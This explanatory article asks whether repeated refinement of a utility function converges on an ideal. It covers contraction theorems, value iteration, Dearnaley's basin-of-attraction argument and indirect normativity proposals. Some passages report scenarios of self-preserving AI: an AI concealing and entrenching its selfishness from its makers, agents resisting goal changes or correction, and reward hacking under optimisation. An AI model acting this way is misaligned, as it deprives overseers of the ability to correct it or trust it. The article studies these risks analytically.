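# Whether repeated refinement of an approximate utility function converges on the ideal one

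## What it means for a sequence of utility functions to converge

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what an agent wants. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The utility function an agent holds may differ from the one it ought to hold, which is called the ideal utility function, U*, if it exists. An agent with finite knowledge and computing power starts from some approximation U_0, and an updating rule turns U_0 into U_1, U_1 into U_2, and so on. The hope is that this sequence reaches U* or comes close enough.

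The hope that refinement converges matters most for value learning, the family of designs in which an AI treats what people value as unknown and learns it from evidence. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) describes the most demanding version, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour well enough that maximising it makes the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that guesses wrong starts with a poor U_0, and Alice's later choices are its evidence for revising it.

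Convergence requires a measure of distance, and the simplest is the largest gap between two utility functions on any single outcome. Doubling every number in a utility function, or adding 7 to all of them, doesn't change the agent's choices, so we first fix a scale: the worst outcome counts 0 and the best counts 1. Suppose U_n then lies within 0.1 of U* on every outcome. The agent can overrate the option it takes by at most 0.1 and underrate the best option by at most 0.1, so its regret (how much worse its choice is than the best available one, measured by U*) is at most 0.2. Other measures include averages that count common situations more heavily than rare ones, and the choice of measure matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an updating rule that pulls approximations together under one weighting of situations and pushes them apart under another.

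### A limit, the right limit, and a known distance

People who say that an agent's values will "converge" may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together.

In the weakest sense, a sequence of utility functions converges if it has a limit, meaning a utility function L such that, for any tolerance, however small, every approximation from some point on lies within that tolerance of L. Ever smaller revisions do not guarantee a limit. For example, a quantity that grows by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any given number, even though the steps shrink towards zero.

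Showing that a sequence of utility functions converges does not show that its limit is U*. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning from people's choices can converge to the wrong limit. In their model, a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour considers both what each delivers and what it is likely to lead to later. The learning method assumes that the person considers only what each delivers. Given unlimited comparisons between single steps, the method still arrives at a definite answer, but it learns the person's forecast of future benefits instead of the benefits themselves, so the assistant becomes sure that Alice loves vegetables.

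The most ambitious claim is that the agent can tell how close its current approximation is to the limit. This requires a rate bound, which is a known maximum for the remaining error. Without one, the agent cannot judge whether U_40 is good enough to act on. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumes unlimited data and computing power, which sets aside practical problems such as an agent using its learned utility function before the function has converged. Some sequences even have limits that no procedure can recognise, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to define the ideal as a limit.

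### Fixed points, contractions and basins

Most guarantees of convergence come from properties of the updating rule F, which produces each approximation from the previous one, so that U_(n+1) = F(U_n). A fixed point is an approximation L that the rule leaves unchanged, so that F(L) = L. An agent that reaches a fixed point stops revising, whether or not L is the ideal utility function.

The limit of a sequence produced by applying a rule repeatedly is usually a fixed point of that rule, but not always. *Hardy-Rogers and Jungck Type Fixed Point Theorems in Perturbed Metric Spaces* (2026) contains a rule that halves every number except 0, which it turns into 1. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 1, gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which converges to 0. But 0 is not a fixed point, because the rule changes it to 1. This can happen only because the rule is discontinuous at 0. When a continuous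 rule produces a sequence that converges, the limit is always a fixed point.

A contraction is an updating rule that shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a constant factor. In symbols, there is one number k below 1 such that, for every pair of approximations U and V,

d(F(U), F(V)) ≤ k · d(U, V),

where d is the distance. Two agents that share the rule and disagree at the start come closer with every revision. Stefan Banach proved the central theorem about such rules in 1922. In words: a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and repeated use of the rule leads there from every starting point, with an error that shrinks by at least the factor k each time. In symbols, there is exactly one L with F(L) = L, and

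d(U_n, L) ≤ kⁿ · d(U_0, L).

In Rawat's proof, if the first revision moves the approximation by some amount s, the second moves it by at most ks, the third by at most k²s, and so on, so the total movement is at most s/(1 − k). The approximations therefore converge to a limit. A contraction is continuous, so that limit is a fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on from 0, and 51, 26.5, 14.25 and so on from 100, and both sequences converge to 2.

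The theorem can fail if either condition is dropped. "Complete" means roughly that the space has no hole where a limit ought to be. If the only numbers allowed are those above 0 and up to 1, halving is a contraction, but repeated halving approaches 0, which is not in the space. Utility functions over a fixed, finite list of outcomes always form a complete space. The theorem also requires a single factor k for all pairs. The rule that turns x into x + 1/x, for numbers from 1 upwards, brings every pair of numbers closer, but by a proportion that dwindles as the numbers grow, so no single k below 1 works for all pairs. Starting from 1, the rule gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, and the sequence grows without limit.

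If the agent's revision rule is a contraction with constant k, the agent can also bound its distance from the limit. *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses* (Gokavarapu, Ch and colleagues, 2026) proves a convenient form of this bound, in which the distance is at most the size of the next revision divided by 1 − k. With k = 0.9, a next revision of 0.01 puts the agent within 0.1 of the limit. With k = 0.99, the same revision puts it only within 1, which is no information if utilities range from 0 to 1. The agent has to know k to use the bound. The limit is also the fixed point of the agent's own rule, and Banach's theorem does not show that this point equals U* or is near it.

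Many rules are not contractions and have several fixed points. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the process converges to it. For example, a rule might turn a number x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, where x could be the weight an agent gives to one of two competing values. Starting from 0.4, the sequence goes to 0.35, then 0.28, and falls toward 0. Starting from 0.6, it goes to 0.65, then 0.72, and rises toward 1. The basin of 0 is everything below 0.5, and the basin of 1 is everything above it. 0.5 is also a fixed point, but a sequence that starts even slightly away from it moves toward 0 or 1. Two agents that start only 0.2 apart can therefore end up giving all their weight to opposite values. Under a contraction, the whole space is a single basin, so the starting point doesn't affect where the process ends up.

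### Why value iteration converges

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward, has a well-known convergence theorem about something called a value function. The name invites confusion. A value function is a forecast: for each situation, how much reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected sum

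r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The reward expresses what the agent is after. The value function only works out where that reward is to be had.

Value iteration computes the forecast for the best possible behaviour, starting from any forecast. Each round replaces the forecast for a situation with the highest value, over the available actions, of the next step's reward plus γ times the old forecast for wherever that step leads. This rule is a contraction with k = γ because, when one round is applied to two different forecasts, the reward for any given action is the same in both and cancels, leaving only their disagreement about the future, multiplied by γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 therefore falls to at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, after 50 rounds.

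Rawat uses the example of a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns 1 per period and wears it out half the time, keeping a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing either costs 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 5.34 for a good machine and 4.31 for a worn one, and value iteration gets within 0.01 of them after 59 rounds, starting from estimates of zero. Value iteration is also guaranteed to converge at a discount factor of 0.99, but it needs 847 rounds to get that close because future rewards carry more weight.

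The forecast that value iteration converges to depends on the reward function, which Chen and colleagues assume the agent knows in advance. They note that one can often relax this assumption, and an agent can estimate the reward function from the rewards it receives, but those are still the true rewards. In value learning, the reward itself is unknown, and the agent has only indirect evidence about it, such as Alice's choice of dinner. Given a mistaken reward, value iteration converges exactly as fast, but to a mistaken forecast. By Rawat's calculation, an error in the reward can become up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large in the value function, which is ten times at a discount factor of 0.9. To carry the theorem over to value learning, someone would have to show that the updating rule is a contraction and, separately, that its fixed point is U*.

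Confusing reward with value can also lead to very bad behavior. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent can reach a goal with a large reward M only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after each success it must wait a long time before it can try again. A designer might instead give the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is large enough and the wait is long enough, the best plan under the altered reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. The agent's true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible average. The error of M/20 is small relative to M but larger than the best average reward the agent could have achieved, so the bound that regret is at most twice the error does not rule out this outcome. Closeness to the ideal therefore has to be measured relative to the differences in outcome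 between the agent's actual options.

### When each revision carries an error

Since the evidence in value learning is imperfect, a useful model has to let each revision do some harm as well as some good. A very simple one follows only the error e_n, the distance from U_n to U*:

e_(n+1) = k e_n + b.

Here k is the share of the old error that survives a revision, and b is the new error the revision adds, for instance because people misreport what they want in a consistent way. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove the general version, with "at most" in place of the equals sign, for any contraction that an agent applies inexactly.

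Take k = 0.8 and b = 0.05. From an error of 1 the sequence runs 0.85, 0.73, 0.63, reaches 0.26 after 20 revisions and settles at 0.25. The resting point is where a revision removes as much error as it adds, at b/(1 − k). An agent that began with the ideal itself would not keep it: its error would climb from 0 to 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 and on towards the same 0.25. If b always pushes in the same direction, the approximations converge and miss the ideal. The miss is not trivial either, since an error of 0.25 can mean a regret of up to 0.5, half the distance between the worst outcome and the best. (If b is random noise that pushes now one way and now another, the approximations may never settle at all, though in the long run they stay within about 0.25 of U*.)

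This is worrying because the agent can observe the size of its own revisions but not e_n, which would require knowing U*. After 19 revisions, the next one moves its utility function by only 0.002, and the rate bound correctly places the function within 0.011 of its limit, yet the function is still 0.26 from the ideal.

Further revisions do not reduce this error, but a smaller k does. At k = 0.5 the error settles at 0.1, while at k = 0.95 it settles at 1, the whole length of the scale. Gokavarapu and colleagues show that the factor 1/(1 − k) is the best possible general bound, because the rules "multiply by k" and "multiply by k, then add b" have fixed points exactly b/(1 − k) apart. The error vanishes if the new errors introduced by each revision shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

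With k above 1, each revision magnifies the error it starts from, and the process diverges. If error is measured from 0 to 1, with k = 1.1 and b = 0.05, an agent that starts with an error of 0.1 reaches the maximum by its tenth revision. The model also holds k and b constant, which is a generous assumption for an agent that can change its own updating rule.

### The positions

On one view, the ideal utility function is by definition the limit of refinement, or whatever a person's values would become given enough time and resources for reflection. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on an AI safety forum, states this as a hypothesis about a single person, separate from the stronger claim that everyone's values would end up in about the same place. Under this definition, refinement cannot converge on the wrong limit, so the remaining questions are whether the limit exists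 and whether anyone could find it.

Others hold that the ideal utility function, or something near enough to it, has a wide basin of attraction, so an agent that starts with a reasonably good approximation and accepts correction will move closer with each revision.

Others deny that there is a single ideal to reach. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that value learning tries to estimate does not exist. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that treating people as utility maximisers excludes other accounts of what values are and makes it harder to align AI with the values of different cultures.

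## The argument that a finite agent must keep revising its utility function

If the ideal utility function has a wide basin of attraction, an agent inside it must have some reason to keep revising its own utility function. This is puzzling, because an agent normally uses its utility function to judge everything else. Roger Dearnaley, an independent researcher and former AI engineer, proposes a reason in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post sets out, in 23 steps, the reasoning by which an AI could conclude that it should bring its utility function closer to what people want.

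Part of this idea predates Dearnaley. A value learner is designed from the start to treat its utility function as an estimate and revise it. Dearnaley cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the observation that such a design has a basin of attraction, and Bostrom's book had forerunners in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dearnaley makes the broader claim that even an AI not designed as a value learner would work out that it ought to become one, provided that it is capable enough and starts close enough to what its makers want.

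### From fallibility to revision

The core of the argument runs as follows.

1. A finite agent makes mistakes, because its senses, memory, knowledge and computing power are limited. Perfect reasoning about evidence would take infinite computation, so every real agent approximates it.
2. The best decision is the one that ever more capable versions of the agent, all with the same purpose, would approach.
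3. An AI gets its purpose from its makers, as a spider's web gets its purpose from the spider.
4. The makers were finite too, and may have made the AI badly. Its purpose is therefore what they would have designed with more knowledge and skill, which may differ from what they did design.
5. The first AIs of a given capability almost certainly have flaws, since their makers were still learning how to make them. Some of the flaws may be in U, the AI's current utility function.
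6. The makers want the AI to decide as they would if they were more capable and had the benefit of hindsight. The AI should therefore replace U with a function U′ that is closer to this ideal, U*.
7. After the change, the AI must still accept all of the above. If U′ leaves it seeing no need for improvement, revision ends while U′ is still flawed.

The last step makes the process recursive, because a good revision has to both improve the utility function and produce an agent that will look for the next improvement.

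Dearnaley uses U loosely, for whatever process an AI uses to rank outcomes, even if nobody could write it down as a list of numbers. Dearnaley also treats the ideal loosely, and thinks a clear direction of improvement is enough even if the decisions of ever more capable versions never settle. A reply to a comment under the post gives the example of two rival ideals that lie in roughly the same direction until the agent gets near them.

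### Why an agent cannot use U to decide whether to replace U

Suppose Alice's assistant has a utility function U that gives 0.9 to a dinner of vegetables and 0.2 to ice cream, and it is considering switching to U′, which reverses those numbers. Judged by U, it should not switch, because it would then serve ice cream instead of vegetables. The same reasoning using U′ favours switching. Neither result depends on what Alice really likes, so neither is evidence about which function is better.

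Dearnaley holds that any self-consistent U ranks keeping U above switching to any alternative. This is slightly too strong, since someone could offer the assistant enough vegetables to make switching worthwhile. But such a bribe has nothing to do with whether U′ is closer to U*, so Dearnaley's main point still holds.

Dearnaley proposes that the agent treat the choice between U and U′ as a factual question about which is closer to U*. The agent assigns a probability to each answer and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as evidence comes in. If it starts at even odds and then observes something four times as likely if U′ is closer than if U is, the probability that U′ is closer rises to 80%. Dearnaley expects evolutionary theory to supply an outline of what people want. Filling in the details would take a large research project in psychology and the other human sciences, along with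 the engineering skill to work out how U and U′ would behave.

This gives the agent a belief about which function is closer to U*, but no reason to act on that belief. An agent that maximises a fixed U could agree that U′ is closer to what its makers want and still keep U, because it is not maximising what its makers want. Dearnaley acknowledges that people in the field widely expect agents to behave this way. He answers that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand that consulting U is uninformative and would rely on the Bayesian comparison instead, as people sometimes do when they reflect on their values and change them.

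A value learner doesn't have this problem. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to Alice preferring vegetables, and a dinner is worth 1 if it is the one she prefers and 0 otherwise. Serving vegetables has an expected value of 0.6. If Alice answers reliably and asking reduces the value by 0.05, asking first has an expected value of 0.95. The learner's own current calculation therefore favours seeking correction, because its goal stays the same while its estimate of that goal changes. This incentive fades as the learner becomes confident, a problem known as fully updated deference. An agent that isn't a value learner must already care about U* at least a little for the Bayesian comparison to motivate it.

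### Three requirements for convergence

Dearnaley gives three requirements. The AI must remain willing to change its utility function for as long as that function differs significantly from U*. The updating process must aim at what people value, so the AI must care about what they value as well as know it. And repeated updates must make net progress towards U* without leaving the basin of attraction.

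The AI must stay willing to improve through every revision, which becomes harder as the number of revisions grows. Suppose each revision has a 99% chance of leaving the AI still willing, independently of the others. If each revision also halves the remaining error, 7 revisions remove 99% of it, and the chance that the AI stays willing throughout is 93%. If each revision removes only 5% of the remaining error, getting equally close takes 90 revisions, and the chance falls to 40%. Slow convergence is therefore riskier than fast convergence, even if both would reach U* given enough time. Dearnaley proposes checking before each change that the AI will still understand and accept the whole argument afterwards.

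Progress towards U* is harder to guarantee, because the argument from finiteness shows that U probably contains errors but not how to remove them. If U and U* are each lists of 1,000 numbers, one for each outcome, the error in U can be measured as the straight-line distance between them. A revision in a random direction brings U closer to U* about 44% of the time if it is a hundredth as long as that distance, but only about 6% of the time if it is a tenth as long. As U gets closer to U*, a revision of the same size becomes larger relative to the remaining distance, so a random revision is more likely to make U worse.

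Evidence can make revisions much better than random, but the same finite agent must interpret it. Dearnaley accepts this and adds that human cognitive biases could derail the project if the AI mistook people's errors for their values. A bad update to a very capable AI could endanger humanity, so Dearnaley recommends that the AI and its makers jointly assess the risk of each change, and that the AI comply if its makers try to shut it down.

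The Bayesian comparison also doesn't account for how much closer one function is to U* than the other. Suppose the comparison picks the better function 60% of the time, a good revision reduces the error by 0.01, and a bad one increases it by 0.02. On average, each revision then adds 0.002 to the error, even though most revisions are improvements. The agent should weigh the sizes of the possible gain and loss as well as their probabilities.

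Even if every revision is an improvement, the sequence may stop short of the ideal, for instance because each revision also adds a small error. In other cases the agent ends up somewhere terrible, which Marklund and colleagues prove can happen when it learns from people's choices. Their proof uses an example in which a goal lies behind an unpleasant state. If the goal's reward is 10 and the wait for another try has a 10% chance of ending at each step, the best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step. With unlimited data, the method that mistakes forecasts for rewards learns a reward of 0 for waiting, 7.5 for the unpleasant state and 9.25 for the goal. An agent that maximises these learned rewards never leaves the unpleasant state, where its true reward is −1 at every step.

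Dearnaley's definition of progress has a further difficulty. U′ counts as closer to U* if it is closer on average over a sample of likely future decisions, with more weight on frequent and important ones. But which decisions are likely depends partly on the agent's utility function, so the weights can change with every revision. Suppose three versions of Alice's assistant have the following errors.

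| | Cooking | Travel | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| U_1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| U_2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the assistant mostly cooks while it holds U_0, U_1 looks much better. If U_1 leads it to spend its time on travel, U_2 looks much better. If U_2 leads it into medicine, U_0 looks much better, and the assistant is back where it started after three apparent improvements. This can't happen if the weights stay fixed, because each switch then lowers the average error. An agent therefore needs to keep the same measure of distance throughout to know whether it is making progress.

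### The makers' purpose and the agent's own aim

The most serious objection concerns the word "purpose". A commenter on Dearnaley's post pointed out that the word can mean either the reason someone made a thing or an aim the thing itself pursues. An AI could understand that its makers intended it to serve them and made a mistake, and still conclude "too bad for them!" Readers had raised a similar objection to *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), the shorter version of the argument that Dearnaley had posted two weeks earlier. One replied that knowing what people want is different from wanting it.

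Dearnaley largely agreed with the commenter, replying that the hard part is consistently getting an AI that acts as if its purpose is to do what people would want. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that already cares to some degree about its makers' wishes. It gives such an AI a reason to correct the remaining errors, but it doesn't explain how to produce the initial concern, which depends on how people train the AI.

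The evidence in both posts comes from questions that test what a model knows about its makers' wishes, and a model that didn't care about those wishes could give the same answers. In the earlier post, Dearnaley asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, whether people would want a mistaken AI to correct its goals. GPT-4 gave a sensible answer about alignment, and Dearnaley took this as a sign that it was already inside the basin. After further questions, the longer post more cautiously described GPT-4 as close to the basin but perhaps not quite in it. For example, GPT-4 had missed that U always favours U.

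To estimate where the basin ends, Dearnaley imagines a spectrum from complete service to the makers to the self-interest of an evolved animal. An AI near the service end accepts that its small remaining self-interest is a construction flaw and lets its makers remove it. An AI near the self-interested end may follow the reasoning and still refuse to change. Somewhere between them is what Dearnaley calls a saddle point, where the two motives cancel. The balance is unstable, so an AI close to that point becomes more devoted to its makers only if it is on the service side.

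Dearnaley argues that the saddle point can't be very close to full alignment, because an AI would need significant self-interest to persist in what it recognises as a mistake. This supports the conclusion that the basin is "of more than infinitesimal size", but it doesn't establish how big the basin is or whether a given training method would land inside it. Dearnaley notes that language models are an obvious worry because they learn from text by people, who are self-interested.

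A reader of the earlier post asked about an AI that is partly aligned, partly selfish and wise enough to hide its selfishness. Dearnaley answered that a slightly selfish AI has no reason to become more selfish, since it would need some ideal of selfishness to aim at. The reader disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to survive in something like its current form might entrench its selfishness and hide it from its makers. Dearnaley repeated that an AI with only slight self-interest would recognise it as a flaw and fix it. Even if Dearnaley is right that selfishness would not grow, an AI could prevent convergence by keeping and concealing the selfishness it already has. The longer post acknowledges that an AI might deceive its makers, and recommends testing whether it really allows them to reduce its self-interest while it is still securely contained.

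Dearnaley derives purpose from evolution, which favours whatever helps an organism pass on its genes. Another commenter asked why this would not justify an AI in maximising its makers' genetic success, which hardly anyone wants. Dearnaley could appeal to what the makers intended, but then the evolutionary account would no longer define U*.

In a later post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Dearnaley still expects nearly aligned AIs to converge to full alignment. He assumes that people have already built AI close enough to alignment to be trusted with learning their values. He also says that human moral intuitions rank only some outcomes, so many utility functions are compatible with them.

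### Closeness on average and regret

Even if every revision reduces the average error, the agent's choices may remain very bad. Suppose an agent can take any of 1,000 actions, of which 999 are worth 0.9 and one is worthless. Its utility function rates the 999 correctly but gives the worthless action a rating of 1. The average error is only 0.001, but the agent picks the worthless action because it has the highest rating, so its regret is 0.9. With a million actions and one such mistake, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the regret would be the same.

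A small average error does guarantee low regret if the average gives every action enough weight. If each action has a weight of at least p, an average error of e limits regret to e/p, because regret can't exceed the sum of the errors on the chosen action and the best action, and both errors have a weight of at least p in the average. In the example, e and p are both 0.001, so the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. An average error of 0.00001 would limit regret to 0.01. The required accuracy therefore depends on the weight of the least likely action, and an agent with an enormous range of possible actions would need an extremely small average error.

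*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related result about agents that learn a reward function from a fixed body of data. For every learning method, there is some true reward function that gives the method, with a probability that stays above a fixed level, a regret of at least the order of

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N).

Here ε is the average squared error of the candidate that best matches the true reward, F is the set of candidates, N is the amount of data and R_max is the largest possible reward. C is larger when the data cover the relevant situations more thinly. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With ε = 0.0001, the first term is 0.1 if C is 100, and 1 if C is 10,000. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular agent may do much better, but a small average error alone doesn't guarantee that.

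Optimisation makes coverage worse because it draws the agent towards actions that its utility function overrates. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this for a common training method that rewards a model for high ratings and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The optimised model multiplies the original probability of each action by exp(rating/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the agent in the example originally chooses among its 1,000 actions at random, the optimised agent picks the worthless action 0.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 13% of the time at β = 0.02 and 96% of the time at β = 0.01. The utility function and its average error are the same in all three cases.

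This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies cases where optimising a flawed reward improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse. An agent that checked its utility function only under mild optimisation could therefore conclude that the function was good enough, and discover that it wasn't only after becoming more capable.

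How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and equal spread, an option that scores M has an expected true value of M/2. Picking the highest score is then still sensible, although a high score overstates the true value on average. If large errors are much more common, so that ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, the paper finds that M and G are negatively correlated among the options with the highest scores. Searching harder among those options then tends to give worse results. The average error doesn't distinguish these cases, so an agent would also need to know how often its utility function is badly wrong.

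Average accuracy is still useful evidence. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested learned reward models for language models against another reward model that stood in for the true one. More accurate models tended to produce lower regret, although the relationship weakened when the prompts used to test accuracy differed from those the model later received. Under stronger optimisation, accuracy on the best responses mattered more, which fits the concern that a powerful agent concentrates on the extremes of its utility function.

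Dearnaley could respond that the proposed average is over decisions, weighted by importance, and that choosing a worthless action is a bad decision however small the average error over actions is. If closeness is measured by how good the agent's choices would be, the example with 1,000 actions no longer works. But the agent would then have to predict which choices it will make under U′, including in situations it has never met, and judge how bad its mistakes would be. The importance of a decision also depends on U*, which the agent doesn't know. A rare decision that could cause a catastrophe might get a tiny weight because the current U doesn't reflect the danger.

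One alternative is to minimise the worst regret across situations instead of the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two approaches for agents that might learn a proxy goal in place of the intended one. Suppose only one training situation in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average, a loss that may be too small for training to correct. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal, and that approximately minimising the worst expected regret avoids this. However, this training measures regret against the intended reward, so using it in Dearnaley's setting would require already having U*.

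Under stronger assumptions, repeated revision can also have a regret guarantee when the agent does not know the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a method that starts with a flawed reward function and repairs it using people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. Some of that behaviour comes from a policy that optimises the current reward function, so people can see the actions that the function overrates. The paper bounds the total regret over all rounds. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people prefer the better of two stretches with a probability that depends in a known way on the difference in reward. Dearnaley's agent would have to show that comparable assumptions hold for human values before it could claim the same guarantee.

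## Defining the ideal as the limit of a process

An agent that is supposed to move closer to U* needs a way to specify U*. One option is to define U* as the limit of a process of refinement and make that limit the agent's goal from the start. *Updating Utility Functions*, a post by Skalse and Shovelain on an AI safety forum, develops a version of this idea.

Skalse and Shovelain begin with the puzzle that people can refer to human values even though nobody can define them or give a reliable procedure for finding out what they are. They doubt that they themselves could pick the right utility function out of a list of candidates, or tell a sound method of finding it from an unsound one. If people can refer to something they know so little about, perhaps a designer could specify an AI's goal in the same way.

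Mathematicians routinely define quantities that they cannot compute directly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the example of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The definition picks out exactly one number, and although no computer could count those primes one by one, a well-known theorem gives an excellent estimate.

Skalse and Shovelain split the problem into three parts. The first is to point to a utility function without writing it out. The second is to clarify that function, by a method that would yield an explicit version given unlimited information. The third is to build an agent that acts sensibly on its current beliefs about the function, seeks information that would clarify it, and resists attempts to replace it with a different one.

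### A goal the agent doesn't have to compute

They propose defining a process P that generates utility functions U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on, and having the agent maximise the limit of the sequence, U_∞. In their example, each round of P runs n emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of people's brains, for m years of the emulated people's own time. The people can talk to each other and consult a copy of the internet. They receive a proposed utility function and notes from the previous round, try to work out what humans want, and pass their best guess and their own notes to the next round. With n = 50 and m = 100, each round would contain 5,000 person-years of thought.

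Nobody has to run P, because it only defines the function the agent should maximise. The agent can learn about that function by any method, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes below some bound without counting them. Skalse and Shovelain stress that the emulated people are only an example, and that any well-defined process with a limit would do.

They expect such an agent to prefer actions that score well under most plausible candidates for U_∞, and to keep its options open until it is confident. It would look for information about U_∞, but not by every available method. If experiments on unwilling people probably score badly under U_∞, the agent has no reason to run them to learn more about U_∞. It would also resist changes that left it pursuing something else, since it judges every plan by U_∞ rather than by its current or future estimates of U_∞.

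An agent that maximises expected utility would sometimes be more cautious than this description suggests. Suppose it has ten equally likely candidates for U_∞. Action A is worth 0.9 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, while action B is worth 0.85 under all ten. The agent picks B, which has an expected value of 0.85 against 0.81 for A, although nine of the ten candidates favour A. But this caution depends on how much probability the agent gives the tenth candidate. If it gave that candidate only 1%, A's expected value would be 0.89 and the agent would choose A.

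The resistance to change also has a drawback, because it applies to the agent's makers. If they discovered after launch that they had chosen the wrong P, the agent would still try to maximise the limit of the P they gave it.

Skalse and Shovelain concede several problems. An agent has to be quite intelligent to reason about something as complicated as P, so the approach would not have worked with the reinforcement learning agents of the time. They don't know how to apply it to an agent that starts below the required level and later passes it. The agent would also need a good way to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. Finally, somebody has to supply a P that has the right limit. They think supplying one might be much easier than inferring people's values from their behaviour, because P doesn't have to be efficient or practical to run.

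Missing information is a harder problem. P can use only the information it starts with, and working out what people value might require an undiscovered fact about the brain. P could request new experiments or surveys, but U_∞ would then depend on events in the world, including some that the agent can influence, and might no longer be well defined.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

The idea of defining a goal by an imagined deliberation is older. Bostrom calls it indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

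Christiano's definition starts from a mathematical model of one person's brain. *Superintelligence 21*, a post summarising part of Bostrom's book, describes the model as the simplest system that would match detailed data collected about a real human. The definition places this virtual person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. The person can make copies of themselves, build a pleasant place to live, assemble a community of collaborators and think for as long as they need. The AI adopts whatever values they eventually decide on.

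Christiano introduced the proposal in a forum post, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012). In the discussion under it, he explained that the deliberation would probably output a single number for the AI to maximize, rather than a utility function. The people in the deliberation could simulate the AI and decide in detail how to reward its behaviour.

This deliberation has to end, whereas Skalse and Shovelain's sequence can go on forever. If it does end, a large enough computer could find the result by running the whole thing. But the emulated people must decide when they have thought enough and avoid starting a computation that never finishes. As a safeguard, Christiano suggested stopping any program after, say, a million years. He also wanted the people to be able to run arbitrarily long computations eventually, which no fixed cut-off allows. Taking a limit removes the need for a stopping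 point, but then there may be no step at which the answer is known.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's definition presents choices about values as choices about implementation. Somebody must decide whose brain to model, when in that person's life to begin, what surroundings to provide and how long to run the simulation. Even deciding whether the simulated person should feel hunger is difficult, because hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, but the experience of hunger may be part of why people care about suffering. Taking the limit, as Skalse and Shovelain do, settles how long to run the simulation but leaves the other three choices open.

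The deliberation could also change the people in it. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* suspected that the outcome might depend chaotically on the person's first decisions about their surroundings. Christiano noted that someone who realised they were in a hypothetical situation might change their mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Another commenter added that if human values are partly selfish, the emulated people might have the AI serve them instead of the people outside. Such a process could converge on something other than U*.

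### The difficulty moves into P

Critics have said that both proposals leave the problem for somebody else to solve. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano, objects that he formalised how to outsource the work to emulated people but not how they would do it. A commenter on *Updating Utility Functions* wrote that the hardest part had been "hidden away" in P. Skalse and Shovelain had argued that other methods of defining an AI's goal share the remaining problems. The commenter answered that, since nobody knows whether those methods work either, the proposal reframes the problem without solving it.

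The reframing is still useful because it separates what the agent should maximise from how the agent finds that out. The definition can therefore use a process that nobody could ever run.

 

The same commenter also argued that, to compete with other AIs, the agent must be able to guess enough about the limit from P and its current U_i. Otherwise it risks "crippling uncertainty", because in principle U_∞ could be anything.

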